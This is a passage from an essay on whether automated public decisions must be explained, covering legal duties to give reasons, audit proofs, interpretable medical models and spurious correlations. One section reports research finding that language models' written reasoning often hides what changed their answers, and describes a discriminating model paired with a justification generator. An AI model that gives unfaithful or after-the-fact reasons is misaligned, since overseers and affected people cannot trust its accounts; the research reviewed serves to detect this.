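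In *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, Dorfman and Harel (2024) argue that decisions made by AI can't count as public decisions, because nobody makes them in the name of the public. In their view, the value of some decisions depends on who makes them and how, as well as on their quality. A decision is the citizens' own only if it is transparent and they can participate in it and challenge it. AI often doesn't meet these conditions, and Dorfman and Harel don't expect this to change with time because they consider the failure structural.

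The claim seems too broad if it covers software that follows enacted rules. If a parliament debates and enacts a formula for housing benefit and lets claimants appeal, a program that applies the formula doesn't reduce the public's authorship. Citizens may even have more say than when a clerk exercises discretion. Dorfman and Harel are more convincing about models that derive rules from old files, because nobody debated or voted on those rules.

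### Judging a system by what it does

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that people have good reasons to want explanations. They want to check whether decisions are fair, keep some control over their lives, and detect harm to society. But she doubts that explanations of automated decisions can achieve these aims.

Suppose a bank gives a rejected mortgage applicant the counterfactual explanation that it would have accepted her if her loan history had been longer. To judge the decision, she also needs to know why the bank uses loan history. A longer history might be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it might merely correlate with wealth, which would be a less fair basis for refusing her.

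Taylor sees several obstacles to explaining automated decisions. It is uncertain whether anyone can reliably identify what made the difference in a complex system's decision. The machine has no reasons of its own to give. The organisation that uses it does have reasons, but it often keeps them secret, and disclosing them would mean far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced. Taylor therefore recommends evaluating systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich or supports racist judicial policies, people can object to it without finding out how it reached its decisions. She compares this to the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than on what misogynists think.

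These obstacles are less serious for public bodies than for banks. Engineers with access to a model can use counterfactuals to find at least some of the facts that made a difference. Unlike the cloud, which nobody designed, a benefits office also has managers and analysts whose reasons a court or parliament can demand. Public authorities already have a duty to give reasons, so scrutiny that would be radical for a bank is normal for them. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve fairness and autonomy. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) take a related position in *No right to an explanation*. They accept that explanations sometimes matter, but think that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

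Taylor also draws on the philosopher Alex John London, who argues from medicine. London too points to drugs, such as lithium, that work although nobody fully understands them, but he adds that trusting explanations can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, a theory that clinical trials eventually showed was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because more of these people developed cancer and died than in the comparison group. When people understand causes this poorly, choosing a less accurate system because someone can explain it puts patients at risk. The same could be true of fraud or child protection, where officials also have plausible theories about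 whom to suspect.

Blackman reviews the debate over medical AI and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all systems that lack an explanation. According to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, even approximate explanations can improve the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI, so there isn't always a trade-off between explanation and good results.

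Lazar replies that the medical comparison depends on conditions that governments often don't meet. Trials can measure whether a treatment works, patients usually have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient both want the patient to recover. But when a judge detains a defendant because software predicts another arrest, nobody can find out whether the prediction was right. Suppose a court releases 600 of 1,000 defendants and the police arrest 90 of them again. The software misclassified 15 per cent of the defendants it classed as safe, but its error rate for the 400 in detention is unknown. Researchers can learn something about that rate by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, but they can't learn what a particular detainee would have done.

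The benefits office is in a better position, because it can check a random sample of claims. But wrongful payments cost it money and wrongful refusals save it money, so it has a motive to look harder for wrongful payments. Anyone who relies on tested results therefore has to consider who does the testing.

Lazar's more fundamental reply is that an argument from accuracy alone would also justify a wise dictator. He imagines somebody who makes every decision by horoscope and does well by chance, and says this person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. But it matters that the success is due to chance, because following the horoscopes would be sensible if the astrologer's predictions had passed rigorous trials for years. Likewise, a parliament that adopts a model because of its published results, and can withdraw it, has not handed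 power to a dictator. It still needs to know what the office counts as a good result and what rules it applies, which error rates alone don't show. Lazar doesn't ask for a model's technical workings, so his disagreement with the defenders of testing is about whether good results can replace this other information.

### Proving that everyone got the same rule

Outcome figures also don't show whether an office applied the same rule to everybody. In *Accountable Algorithms*, which Loi's group relies on, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) call this property procedural regularity and want computer systems to prove it. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes their method as combining two cryptographic tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, to produce an audit log that anyone can check.

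The commitment is the digital fingerprint that the office publishes in advance. To make it, the office combines its rule R with a long random number r. Outsiders can't work out the rule from the result, C, and the office can't later produce a different rule that fits C. With each decision it then publishes a zero-knowledge proof of a statement such as:

There are an R and an r such that C = commit(R, r) and R(this claimant's file) = 0.65.

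The proof convinces people that the statement is true without revealing R or r. A simple game shows how. Ann wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours. Ben holds them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, shows them again, and asks Ann whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would have to guess, and her chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million ((½)²⁰). After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

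The proofs would expose an office that secretly used a stricter model for one claimant. Software has an advantage over people here, because nobody could produce such a proof for a team of caseworkers. An LSE blog post argues more generally that a computer system's decisions can be much easier to review than those of a team of bureaucrats.

But Robodebt could have passed this test, since a program can apply an unlawful formula consistently to everyone. A claim with somebody else's tax record attached could also pass, because the program would have applied the right rule to the wrong file. A secret rule doesn't satisfy Lazar, who wants people to know the rules in advance, and it could breach the French Constitutional Council's condition on protected secrets.

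The technique is more useful when combined with disclosure to a few people. Publishing every detail of a fraud model might help fraudsters evade it. Lazar answers that officials can explain such systems to elected representatives in a secure setting. Other citizens would have to trust that the office uses the model it showed their representatives, but Kroll's method could prove that it does. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes similar proofs for secret rules about access to encrypted data.

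The computation required is an obstacle. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published an account of one such system whose builders still had to reduce the computation it needed and extend it beyond logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. People can often understand a logistic regression model once they have access to it, so at that stage the technique could help with secret models but not yet with the most complex ones.

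### When a single case goes wrong

Suppose an opaque model wrongly refuses 100 of 10,000 applicants, while a rule that officials can explain wrongly refuses 300. The opaque model clearly produces better results. But for an applicant among the 100, its low error rate only makes it harder to convince anyone that the office made a mistake. She has little chance of proving the mistake unless she knows which facts the office relied on.

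Defenders of testing can answer that 200 fewer people need to appeal under the opaque model. If nobody can appeal successfully without an explanation, the explained rule does as well only if two-thirds of its 300 wrongful refusals are overturned. If one in ten of the 100 people the opaque model wrongly refuses succeeds anyway, perhaps by resubmitting all their documents, 90 remain, and appeals have to correct 210 of the explained rule's 300 mistakes, or 70 per cent. That is a lot to expect of applicants who may be ill, busy or afraid of the office.

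Often, though, an office can provide both an explanation and tested results. It can use the more accurate model, tell each applicant which facts counted against her, and have an official who hasn't seen the score decide any appeal. The official's fresh decision also tests the model's result in that case. Successful appeals would show the office where its model goes wrong, so explanations can improve the testing.

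Under Lazar's theory, an office could meet its duty to this applicant by explaining the whole system, or in sensitive cases by giving an explanation only to her representatives. Vredenburgh offers her more, but also thinks that explaining the general rule is often enough. In Vredenburgh's example, Robodebt, once campaigners had publicised the averaging method, people could correct their debts without knowing the details of their own calculations. That worked because all those debts had the same flaw. Someone whose file contained a stranger's tax record could read a perfect description of the general rule and still not discover the mistake.

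### Explanations that people cannot use

In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs that involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, complained to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that the companies were using the tests to discriminate. Although the case might suggest that evidence is enough, since Behm never received an explanation, Vredenburgh replies that most people in his position don't have a lawyer for a father and would not have complained. They would need to know why the employers considered the test relevant before they could see that something was wrong with it.

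The case can also count against Vredenburgh, because the father's legal training made a difference that an explanation alone might not have made. Someone without help, time or confidence might not act even on a full account of the test. Vredenburgh accepts much of this. She says that people can't use an explanation to overturn a refusal of benefits without an appeals process, and that an appeals process doesn't help people who can't tell whether they should appeal.

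American discrimination law avoids some of the problem by using results to trigger an explanation. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a hiring procedure as suspect if it selects one group at less than about 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. If an employer hires 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the women's rate is 70 per cent of the men's, and the employer may have to justify its procedure. The rejected women don't have to understand the procedure or notice the disparity, but this protection works only when mistakes form a pattern.

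A person who can't act on an explanation may still benefit if someone else can. A legal adviser could use the grounds the office gave for its decision to win an appeal, and a journalist could compare them with those in other cases. This help may come too late for a tenant who has lost her housing benefit. She would be better protected if the office checked a sample of its refusals without waiting for complaints, and kept paying her until someone had heard her appeal.

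## Whether the stated reasons must be the ones that produced the decision

If an office refuses a benefit for one reason but states another, a legal adviser who refutes the stated reason will achieve little, because the office can refuse again. Suppose the municipality writes to Parent A that one hospital stay in two years is too few for her child's asthma to count as serious. But a model had recommended the refusal mainly because of her postcode. It was trained on years of decisions in which caseworkers turned down most claims from her district. A language model then wrote the letter. Everything in the letter may be true, and it may give a normative reason for the refusal, but the number of hospital stays had little to do with the outcome. People who agree that Parent A should get case reasons disagree about whether this matters.

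### If human motives are hidden too

Nobody can observe how a caseworker's neurons produce a refusal, yet the law accepts the reasons the caseworker writes down. One argument is that the law should therefore accept equally good reasons from a machine, whether or not those reasons produced the decision. Sarid and Ben-Zvi call this the "universal inscrutability argument" and reject it in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*.

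Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept that the brain is opaque but think this is irrelevant, because facts about neurons can't count in favour of refusing a benefit. Administrative law asks for the official's motivating reasons, which people can usually report when asked. Officials sometimes lie or make mistakes about their reasons, but Sarid and Ben-Zvi don't think this makes human reasoning incomprehensible. Lawyers can criticise an official's reasons because lawyers and officials think in much the same way. A model that predicts from a vast number of subtle correlations has no motivating reasons to report.

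Their objection covers predictions that a person can't check on receiving them, such as that a defendant will reoffend, but not a face-recognition match.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi regard giving reasons as a form of respect. They imagine an official who refuses a benefit and, when the applicant asks why, describes only how she was appointed and how she guards against bias. This might reassure the applicant, but it wouldn't explain the refusal. They also worry about the cumulative effect of more and more people losing benefits or visas because of predictions that nobody understands. The sociologist Max Weber called the modern world "disenchanted", meaning that people believe they could find out how things work if they wanted to. Sarid and Ben-Zvi see a danger that people could lose this belief about public administration, but they think accurate predictions may often justify the risk.

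Slosser and Olsen (2025) defend the universal inscrutability argument in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*. Both also co-wrote *What's in the Box?*, which proposed the administrative Turing test. They agree that neurons are irrelevant, but think a caseworker's private motives are irrelevant too. A refusal may be correct in law even if she refused the claim because she dislikes the applicant. They argue that only the quality of the justifying reasons matters, and that a machine can supply good ones without having motives. If any motives matter, they are the institution's. An official who has to elaborate on a refusal must reconstruct why the municipality refused, which may differ from her own reasons. Slosser and Olsen suggest that opaque software may even be preferable to opaque people, who tend to fit explanations to their behaviour afterwards.

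This reply works best where the law leaves only one correct answer. If Parent A's child is 19, the municipality must refuse, and a letter that gives the child's age justifies the refusal whatever prompted it. The reply is much weaker where an authority has a choice. Suppose a city may refuse hardship grants to people who apply late, but may also overlook the delay. One hundred people apply late, 50 from one district and 50 from elsewhere. The city refuses 36 people from the district and four of the others. Each of the 40 letters gives lateness as the reason, and each applicant was late, so someone who judged each letter by its quality would find nothing wrong. But lateness can't explain why the city refused these 40 people and paid the other 60, who were also late.

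### How well people know their own reasons

Sarid and Ben-Zvi may be too confident that people can report their reasons. In an experiment the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers examined four pairs of stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the experimenters asked whether position had influenced their choice, almost all the shoppers denied it.

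In a 2005 study by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, participants looked at photographs of two faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenters sometimes used a conjuring trick to hand them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they often explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected, and some mentioned details that only that face had.

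These choices were trivial, and the participants kept no notes. A caseworker who works through a statutory checklist and records each answer has much better evidence of her own reasons. But officials who predict whether somebody will reoffend or repay a loan often rely partly on hunches, and training may not help much. Research suggests that publicity about court cases affects judges and jurors similarly, even though judges try to be impartial.

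Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard. People normally explain their actions by their beliefs and desires. If Mary says she stayed at home on Saturday because she had spent too much that week and wants to buy a home, nobody expects her to describe her brain states. Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of automated decisions at a similar level, such as which factors weighed most and which changes would have altered the result. They fear that stricter demands could keep better systems out of the areas that need them most. *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, quotes researchers who make a similar complaint about rules that favour less accurate humans whom "we delude ourselves to understand". The magazine adds that somebody first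 has to show that the algorithm is more accurate.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises before rejecting it. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, people are mistaken to want it to be more transparent. The second premise is doubtful even if the stocking and face experiments are convincing. If people are poor at reporting their reasons, that is a reason to check them more carefully, as public administration already does with written records, second opinions and appeals.

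Two philosophers who defend a double standard argue that a program is far easier to inspect and alter than a brain, so people are more responsible for how a program works. Their example is the Boeing 737 Max that crashed off Indonesia in 2018, killing 189 people. Saying that the flight-control software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down omits the crucial fact that the software relied on a single sensor, which was faulty. They also point out that a neural network may use combinations of inputs that match no human concept, and then nobody can explain its output in terms of anything like beliefs.

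Whether anyone can discover that Parent A's letter gives the wrong reason matters more to her than whether people or machines are more opaque in general. A court can question a caseworker, read her emails and compare her other decisions, and engineers can rerun a model with a different postcode.

### Legal rules against convenient reasons

Danish law requires reasons to be truthful, which according to *What's in the Box?* means that they must correctly set out "the grounds that support the decision". On a lenient reading, this could mean only that the municipality may not invent facts or misstate the law. On a strict reading, it could mean that the municipality must give the grounds on which it actually decided. German law is closer to the strict reading because it requires the authority to state the main reasons that gave rise to its decision. Slosser and Olsen's view that only quality matters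 fits the lenient reading but is hard to reconcile with the strict one.

In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies*, which Sarid and Ben-Zvi cite, the English Court of Appeal identified two purposes of the duty to give reasons. The losing side should know why it lost, and having to give reasons makes the judge think more carefully, so the decision is more likely to rest on the evidence. A letter that software writes after the decision serves neither purpose if the real grounds were different.

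In the United States, *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) established that courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted. The managers of a utility company had bought shares in it during a reorganisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange these shares on the same terms as other shareholders. The Commission relied on what it took to be established judge-made rules about managers' duties, but the Supreme Court held that those rules didn't support the refusal. The Commission's lawyers also defended the refusal by appealing to the agency's experience. The Court wouldn't uphold the refusal on that ground, because the Commission hadn't relied on it when making the decision. The Commission then refused again, this time relying on its experience and the statute, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

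The rule is more than a formality, even though the managers lost in the end, because it stops lawyers from defending a decision with a reason that nobody with the authority to decide had considered. It also lets the person affected know which argument to answer. Under such a rule, if Parent A proves that there were three more hospital stays, the municipality can't tell the court that home care was unnecessary anyway. To rely on that reason, it has to make a new decision, which she can then contest.

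*Chenery* fits Slosser and Olsen's point about institutions, because the grounds that count are those in the agency's record, whatever an individual commissioner privately thought. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is harder for them to accommodate. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted the 2020 census to ask about citizenship, and he said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. But the evidence showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his department had looked for another agency to request it. The Supreme Court concluded that the stated reason seemed contrived. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions", and the Court sent the matter back to the department. The government later dropped the question.

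The Court considered motivating reasons, but it also asked whether including the question was a reasonable choice on the evidence, and found that it was. Sarid and Ben-Zvi think it considered only motivating reasons. The additional finding makes the case even better support for their position, because it shows that the Court rejected a respectable reason on the ground that it wasn't the real one.

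These protections are limited, because American courts normally look behind an agency's record only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, and they don't reject a genuine reason merely because the agency had other, unstated reasons. Sarid and Ben-Zvi point out that a model never shows bad faith. The municipality may sincerely believe the letter its software wrote to Parent A, so a rule aimed at dishonest officials might not help her.

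### Whether written reasoning determines a model's answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which might seem to supply what Sarid and Ben-Zvi say is missing. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and call it faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets two conditions. The reasoning must be sufficient, meaning that it determines the answer, and necessary, meaning that the model really uses it. When both hold, the prompt affects the answer only through the reasoning:

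prompt → reasoning → answer

In an unfaithful case, the prompt also affects the answer directly. The reasoning may then fit the answer perfectly, even though the model would have given the same answer without it. Similarly, Parent A's letter supports the refusal, but the refusal didn't depend on it.

Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) asked a model a multiple-choice question, then repeated it with an opening sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favoured a different option. If the model switched to the professor's option, the hint had changed its answer, and the researchers could check whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, reports similar tests. When a hint had changed the answer, the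 written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time on average, and that of DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

A model's stated reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models tended to answer yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of such rationalisation was 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first.

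Other tests interfere with the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four: asking for the answer without any reasoning, inserting mistakes into the reasoning, rephrasing it, and replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same despite a serious mistake or the filler, the model probably didn't need the reasoning. The paper reports that larger models were generally more faithful on these tests. However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites the researchers who devised the tests as evidence that larger models may be less faithful, which is closer to what those researchers concluded in 2023.

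*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also mentions evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, and that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A simple benefits claim may need very little reasoning, so a model could settle on a refusal at once and then produce a page of reasons that made no difference to the decision.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead a model to consider different facts, and those facts might determine the answer. The written reasoning would then be incomplete but not false. This is a fair criticism of the hint tests, though the experiments used fairly small models. It doesn't help Parent A much, because the omitted influence may be the one that makes the decision unlawful. Companies have also replaced most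 of the models behind these figures, and newer ones may do better or worse, so a public body would have to test the model it uses, on the kinds of cases it decides.

### Finding a reason for almost any decision

An organisation can use true and relevant reasons to hide the faults of a bad system. In *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (2023), Zhou and Joachims consider an organisation that wants to defend its system rather than reveal its faults. They paired a decision model deliberately built to discriminate with a separate program that searched for justifications. Most of the people affected could receive a justification that held up when checked, as long as they couldn't compare their cases.

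When Zhou and Joachims looked at all the decisions together, the justifications often contradicted each other. This didn't prove dishonesty, because short explanations of an honest system can also conflict when they leave out exceptions. They found no obvious level of contradiction at which an auditor could conclude that the justifications were malicious.

A justification is easy to find because a file contains so many facts. Suppose a file contains 20 unrelated facts, each with a one-in-ten chance of counting against the applicant on some plausible view. The chance that at least one does is about 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰). Someone who only wants to defend a refusal can choose whichever fact sounds best. The secondary model in Justifiable AI could select a fact in the same way.

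### What makes a decision seem fair

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested how reasons affect people's opinion of a decision. They showed each of 4,250 people in Germany three imaginary decisions by public authorities. The decisions concerned an Afghan asylum seeker who wanted to move from Cologne to Hamburg to be near his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place within walking distance, and a student who had applied for a master's course in psychology. Some groups saw decisions signed by an official, while others saw a notice that the decisions were fully automated.

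Some participants saw no reasons. Others saw only a general rule, or only an empty assurance that the decision followed the applicable regulations. The rest saw the rule and either the fact that decided the case or a change that could have led to a different result. For example, the mother learned either that the centres she had named had no free places or that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away. Participants rated fairness from 1 to 7. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the average rating compared with no reasons.

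| Reasons in the letter | Official's decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Empty assurance | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Rule and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Rule and deciding fact | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Without reasons, participants rated automated decisions almost 0.6 points lower than officials' decisions. With individual reasons, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points. This is good evidence that people want an authority to deal with their own case, whether an official or an automated system makes the decision. But the assurance that the regulations had been followed also raised the ratings, although people expect at least that much of any authority. In the university case, when an official had signed the letter, participants thought the assurance was fairer than the general rule and about as fair as individual reasons.

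The participants had nothing at stake and no file to check. Even if the daycare centres had had free places, the letter would have read the same and presumably received the same rating. The experiment therefore measured how fair the reasons sound, which isn't enough to show that they are good. For a reason to be good, the facts must be true and legally relevant, and the authority must treat other people in the same position alike. Someone who reads a single letter can't judge most of this.

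Some researchers recommend giving the public justifications instead of full access to the decision process, because they expect this to make automated decisions more acceptable. They may be right about acceptance, but an authority that chose its letters for that effect would have an incentive to make them sound individual and no incentive to make them true.

### Removing the stated reason

The most direct way to test whether a stated reason affected a decision is to remove it and see whether the decision changes. *Position* (2026) describes such a test for language models. Researchers change the factors described as decisive in the written reasoning, put them in a new prompt, and check whether the model behaves as its reasoning implied. The test also works when one model recommends a decision and another writes the letter explaining it.

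Suppose the municipality tests 200 refusals that cite too few hospital stays. It adds the missing stays to a copy of each file and runs the model again. In 150 cases the recommendation changes from refusal to payment, so the stated reason made a difference. The other 50 claims may have failed on more than one ground. If a letter also said that home care was unnecessary, adding hospital stays would not be enough to change the result. The municipality therefore edits the copies of those 50 files to remove every ground stated in the letters, and 30 more recommendations change. In the remaining 20 cases, the refusal didn't depend on anything in the letter.

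Passing this test doesn't show that a letter is complete. In the city that refused hardship grants mainly to one district, every refused applicant would have received the money if they had applied on time, so lateness would pass the test. The municipality therefore also has to change facts that shouldn't matter, such as the postcode, in all 200 files. If changing only the postcode turns a refusal into a payment, the letter has left out something important. The altered files have to be realistic, because a model may produce odd results for a child with five hospital stays and no medication.

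An authority can't repeat the test on the same caseworker, who would remember the first version of the file. It can randomly assign caseworkers versions that differ in one fact, but this shows only how the office behaves on average. The stated reasons for an individual decision are therefore easier to check when they come from software, as long as the authority has kept the software version it used.

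Where an official approves a model's recommendations, the municipality needs to test the official as well as the model. If the official checks the medical file and would not sign a refusal whose stated reason was false, the stated reason is a real ground of the municipality's decision, even if the model relied on something else. The municipality could check this by giving officials some draft refusals that the file plainly contradicts and counting how many they sign.

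## What reliable behaviour and debugging require

When the municipality removes a stated reason and reruns the model, it tests only outputs, so it doesn't need to know how the model works inside. Engineers can find many other faults the same way. Whether such tests are enough depends on whether the engineers want to detect a fault, locate its cause, or predict how the system will behave on cases unlike those they tested.

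Suppose the benefits office checks a random sample of claims and discovers that its model misses most of the fraud in one town. The office has detected a fault without looking inside the model, but to repair it, the office has to find the cause. Perhaps clerks in that town type second addresses into a notes field that the model doesn't use. The office could confirm this by copying the addresses into the right field and rerunning the model on those claims, but somebody has to suspect the notes field first. Tests on this year's claims also won't show how the model will score next year's if the office replaces its paper form with an online one.

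### The pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that neural networks were the most accurate. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. On one set of records, the neural networks reached 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients.

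The warning came from another method, which produced rules that people could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched the records because hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk of death below that of other patients. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. A hospital that relied on it might have sent home some of the patients who most needed to be admitted.

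Test accuracy couldn't reveal the fault, because the test patients had received the same special care. If 5 per cent of asthmatic patients die after intensive care and 20 per cent would die without it, a model that predicts 5 per cent matches the test records exactly, while a corrected model that predicts 20 per cent appears to overestimate the risk fourfold. An engineer who relied on test accuracy would therefore choose the dangerous model.

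An engineer could have found the problem by adding asthma to the file of a patient without it and seeing the predicted risk fall. This test works however opaque the model is, but the engineer has to think of testing asthma, and then every other condition that leads doctors to treat people more aggressively. Caruana and colleagues explain that the project rejected the networks because the researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern but couldn't tell what else needed removing. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually intensive treatment, and the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

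Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the project. It has the form

log-odds of death = constant + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve for one input, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of inputs, such as age and cancer. Training determines their shapes, and a person can view each curve as a graph and each pairwise function as a heat map. Adding one point to the log-odds multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises the risk for a patient who would otherwise have a 10 per cent risk to at least 23 per cent.

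The readable model had an AUC of 0.858 on patients outside its training data, slightly better than random forests (0.846) and boosted trees (0.849), which are much harder to follow. Its graph for asthma made the lower predicted risk easy to see, and an engineer could repair the model by deleting or redrawing that term. Other graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably for similar reasons. Nobody had noticed these patterns in the 1990s. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* points out that the old rule-based system gave no warning about chest pain because it had not learned a rule about it, although the neural network probably had learned the pattern. The case strongly supports Rudin's preference for interpretable models, since the readable model revealed faults that nobody was looking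 for and was no less accurate.

Reading a model also helps predict how it will behave on new kinds of cases. The graph for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contained no patients with a recorded rate in that range. Hospitals had entered normal rates as zero. If a hospital started to record every heart rate, most of its patients would have values that were absent from the training data. Tests on the old records would not have revealed this problem.

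But the graphs didn't show which patterns were faults. A doctor had to recognise that the asthma pattern was implausible and know how hospitals treat asthmatic patients. Caruana and colleagues caution against reading their model as an explanation of what causes death. It describes correlations, and a curve can change when builders add or remove another input. The researchers couldn't tell, for instance, whether a small jump in risk at about age 67 reflected retirement, a change in health insurance or something else.

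Models also get harder to read as they grow. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They suggest sorting the terms by importance and show the six that add most to a patient's risk. Anyone could inspect a dangerous term ranked three-hundredth, but probably nobody would read that far down the list.

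### Looking for a fault that nobody has named

If a model isn't readable, engineers can try post-hoc explanations. LIME exposed the classifier that relied on the word "Posting", but that fault was obvious once anyone saw the word. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for.

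The researchers deliberately built faults into image models. One model estimated a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. The researchers pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of the youngest group, so the model could recognise that group by the tag instead of the bones. For other models, they used a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. These features are called spurious signals because they go with the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to it.

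To confirm that a model relied on the tag, the researchers took images it had assigned to other groups, added the tag, and counted how many it moved to the youngest group. If 180 of 200 images moved, the score would be 0.9. They classed a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85 and as sound if it scored below 0.1. This check tests only the model's outputs and detects the fault without any explanation, but only someone who already suspects the tag would run it.

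The researchers then compared three kinds of explanation. The first highlights the parts of an image that mattered most. The second, TCAV, measures how far the output depends on a concept that a person has specified. The third ranks the training images by their influence on the result. When an image contained the tag, the highlighting methods generally pointed to it, but they tended to do so even for sound models that ignored the tag. The blurred background was difficult to detect even when the researchers knew about it.

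Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that explanations of images without the tag gave no usable warning, but their figures are less clear-cut. They compared highlighted images from faulty and sound models on a scale where 1 means identical and 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity. For the tag, three of the four highlighting methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, so the explanations from the two kinds of model looked quite different. However, an engineer usually has only one model and no sound version to compare it with.

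Their experiment with people is more informative for that reason. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use. A rating of 1 meant "definitely not" and 5 meant "definitely". Some participants knew which spurious signals to watch for and others didn't. These are the median ratings for the faulty models:

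| What participants saw | Did not know of possible signals | Knew of possible signals |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted parts of the image | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more doubtful, but a rating of 3 is not a rejection, and people who saw influential training images also gave the sound model a 3. The median rating fell below the midpoint only for participants who knew what to look for and had a method that let them name it and test for it.

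*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes the opposite view, that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. Both views could be right, because a measurement can detect signs of a spurious correlation that people miss.

All of Adebayo's models worked on images. A benefits model uses named columns, and an engineer who sees that "office code" contributed 0.30 to a fraud score is more likely to spot the problem than one who sees a highlighted patch. But tables can also contain misleading signals that are hard to spot, like the blurred background. If clerks leave the income field blank when they plan to telephone a suspicious claimant, a model may learn to rely on the blank, and an explanation that lists only "income" won't make this obvious.

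### Idaho's budget tool

In Idaho, the formula was readable, but there was a problem with the data behind it. About 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities received care at home or in the community through Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. An assessor recorded each person's needs, and software used these records to calculate an annual budget. For one woman, K.C., the software started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and adjusted for other items.

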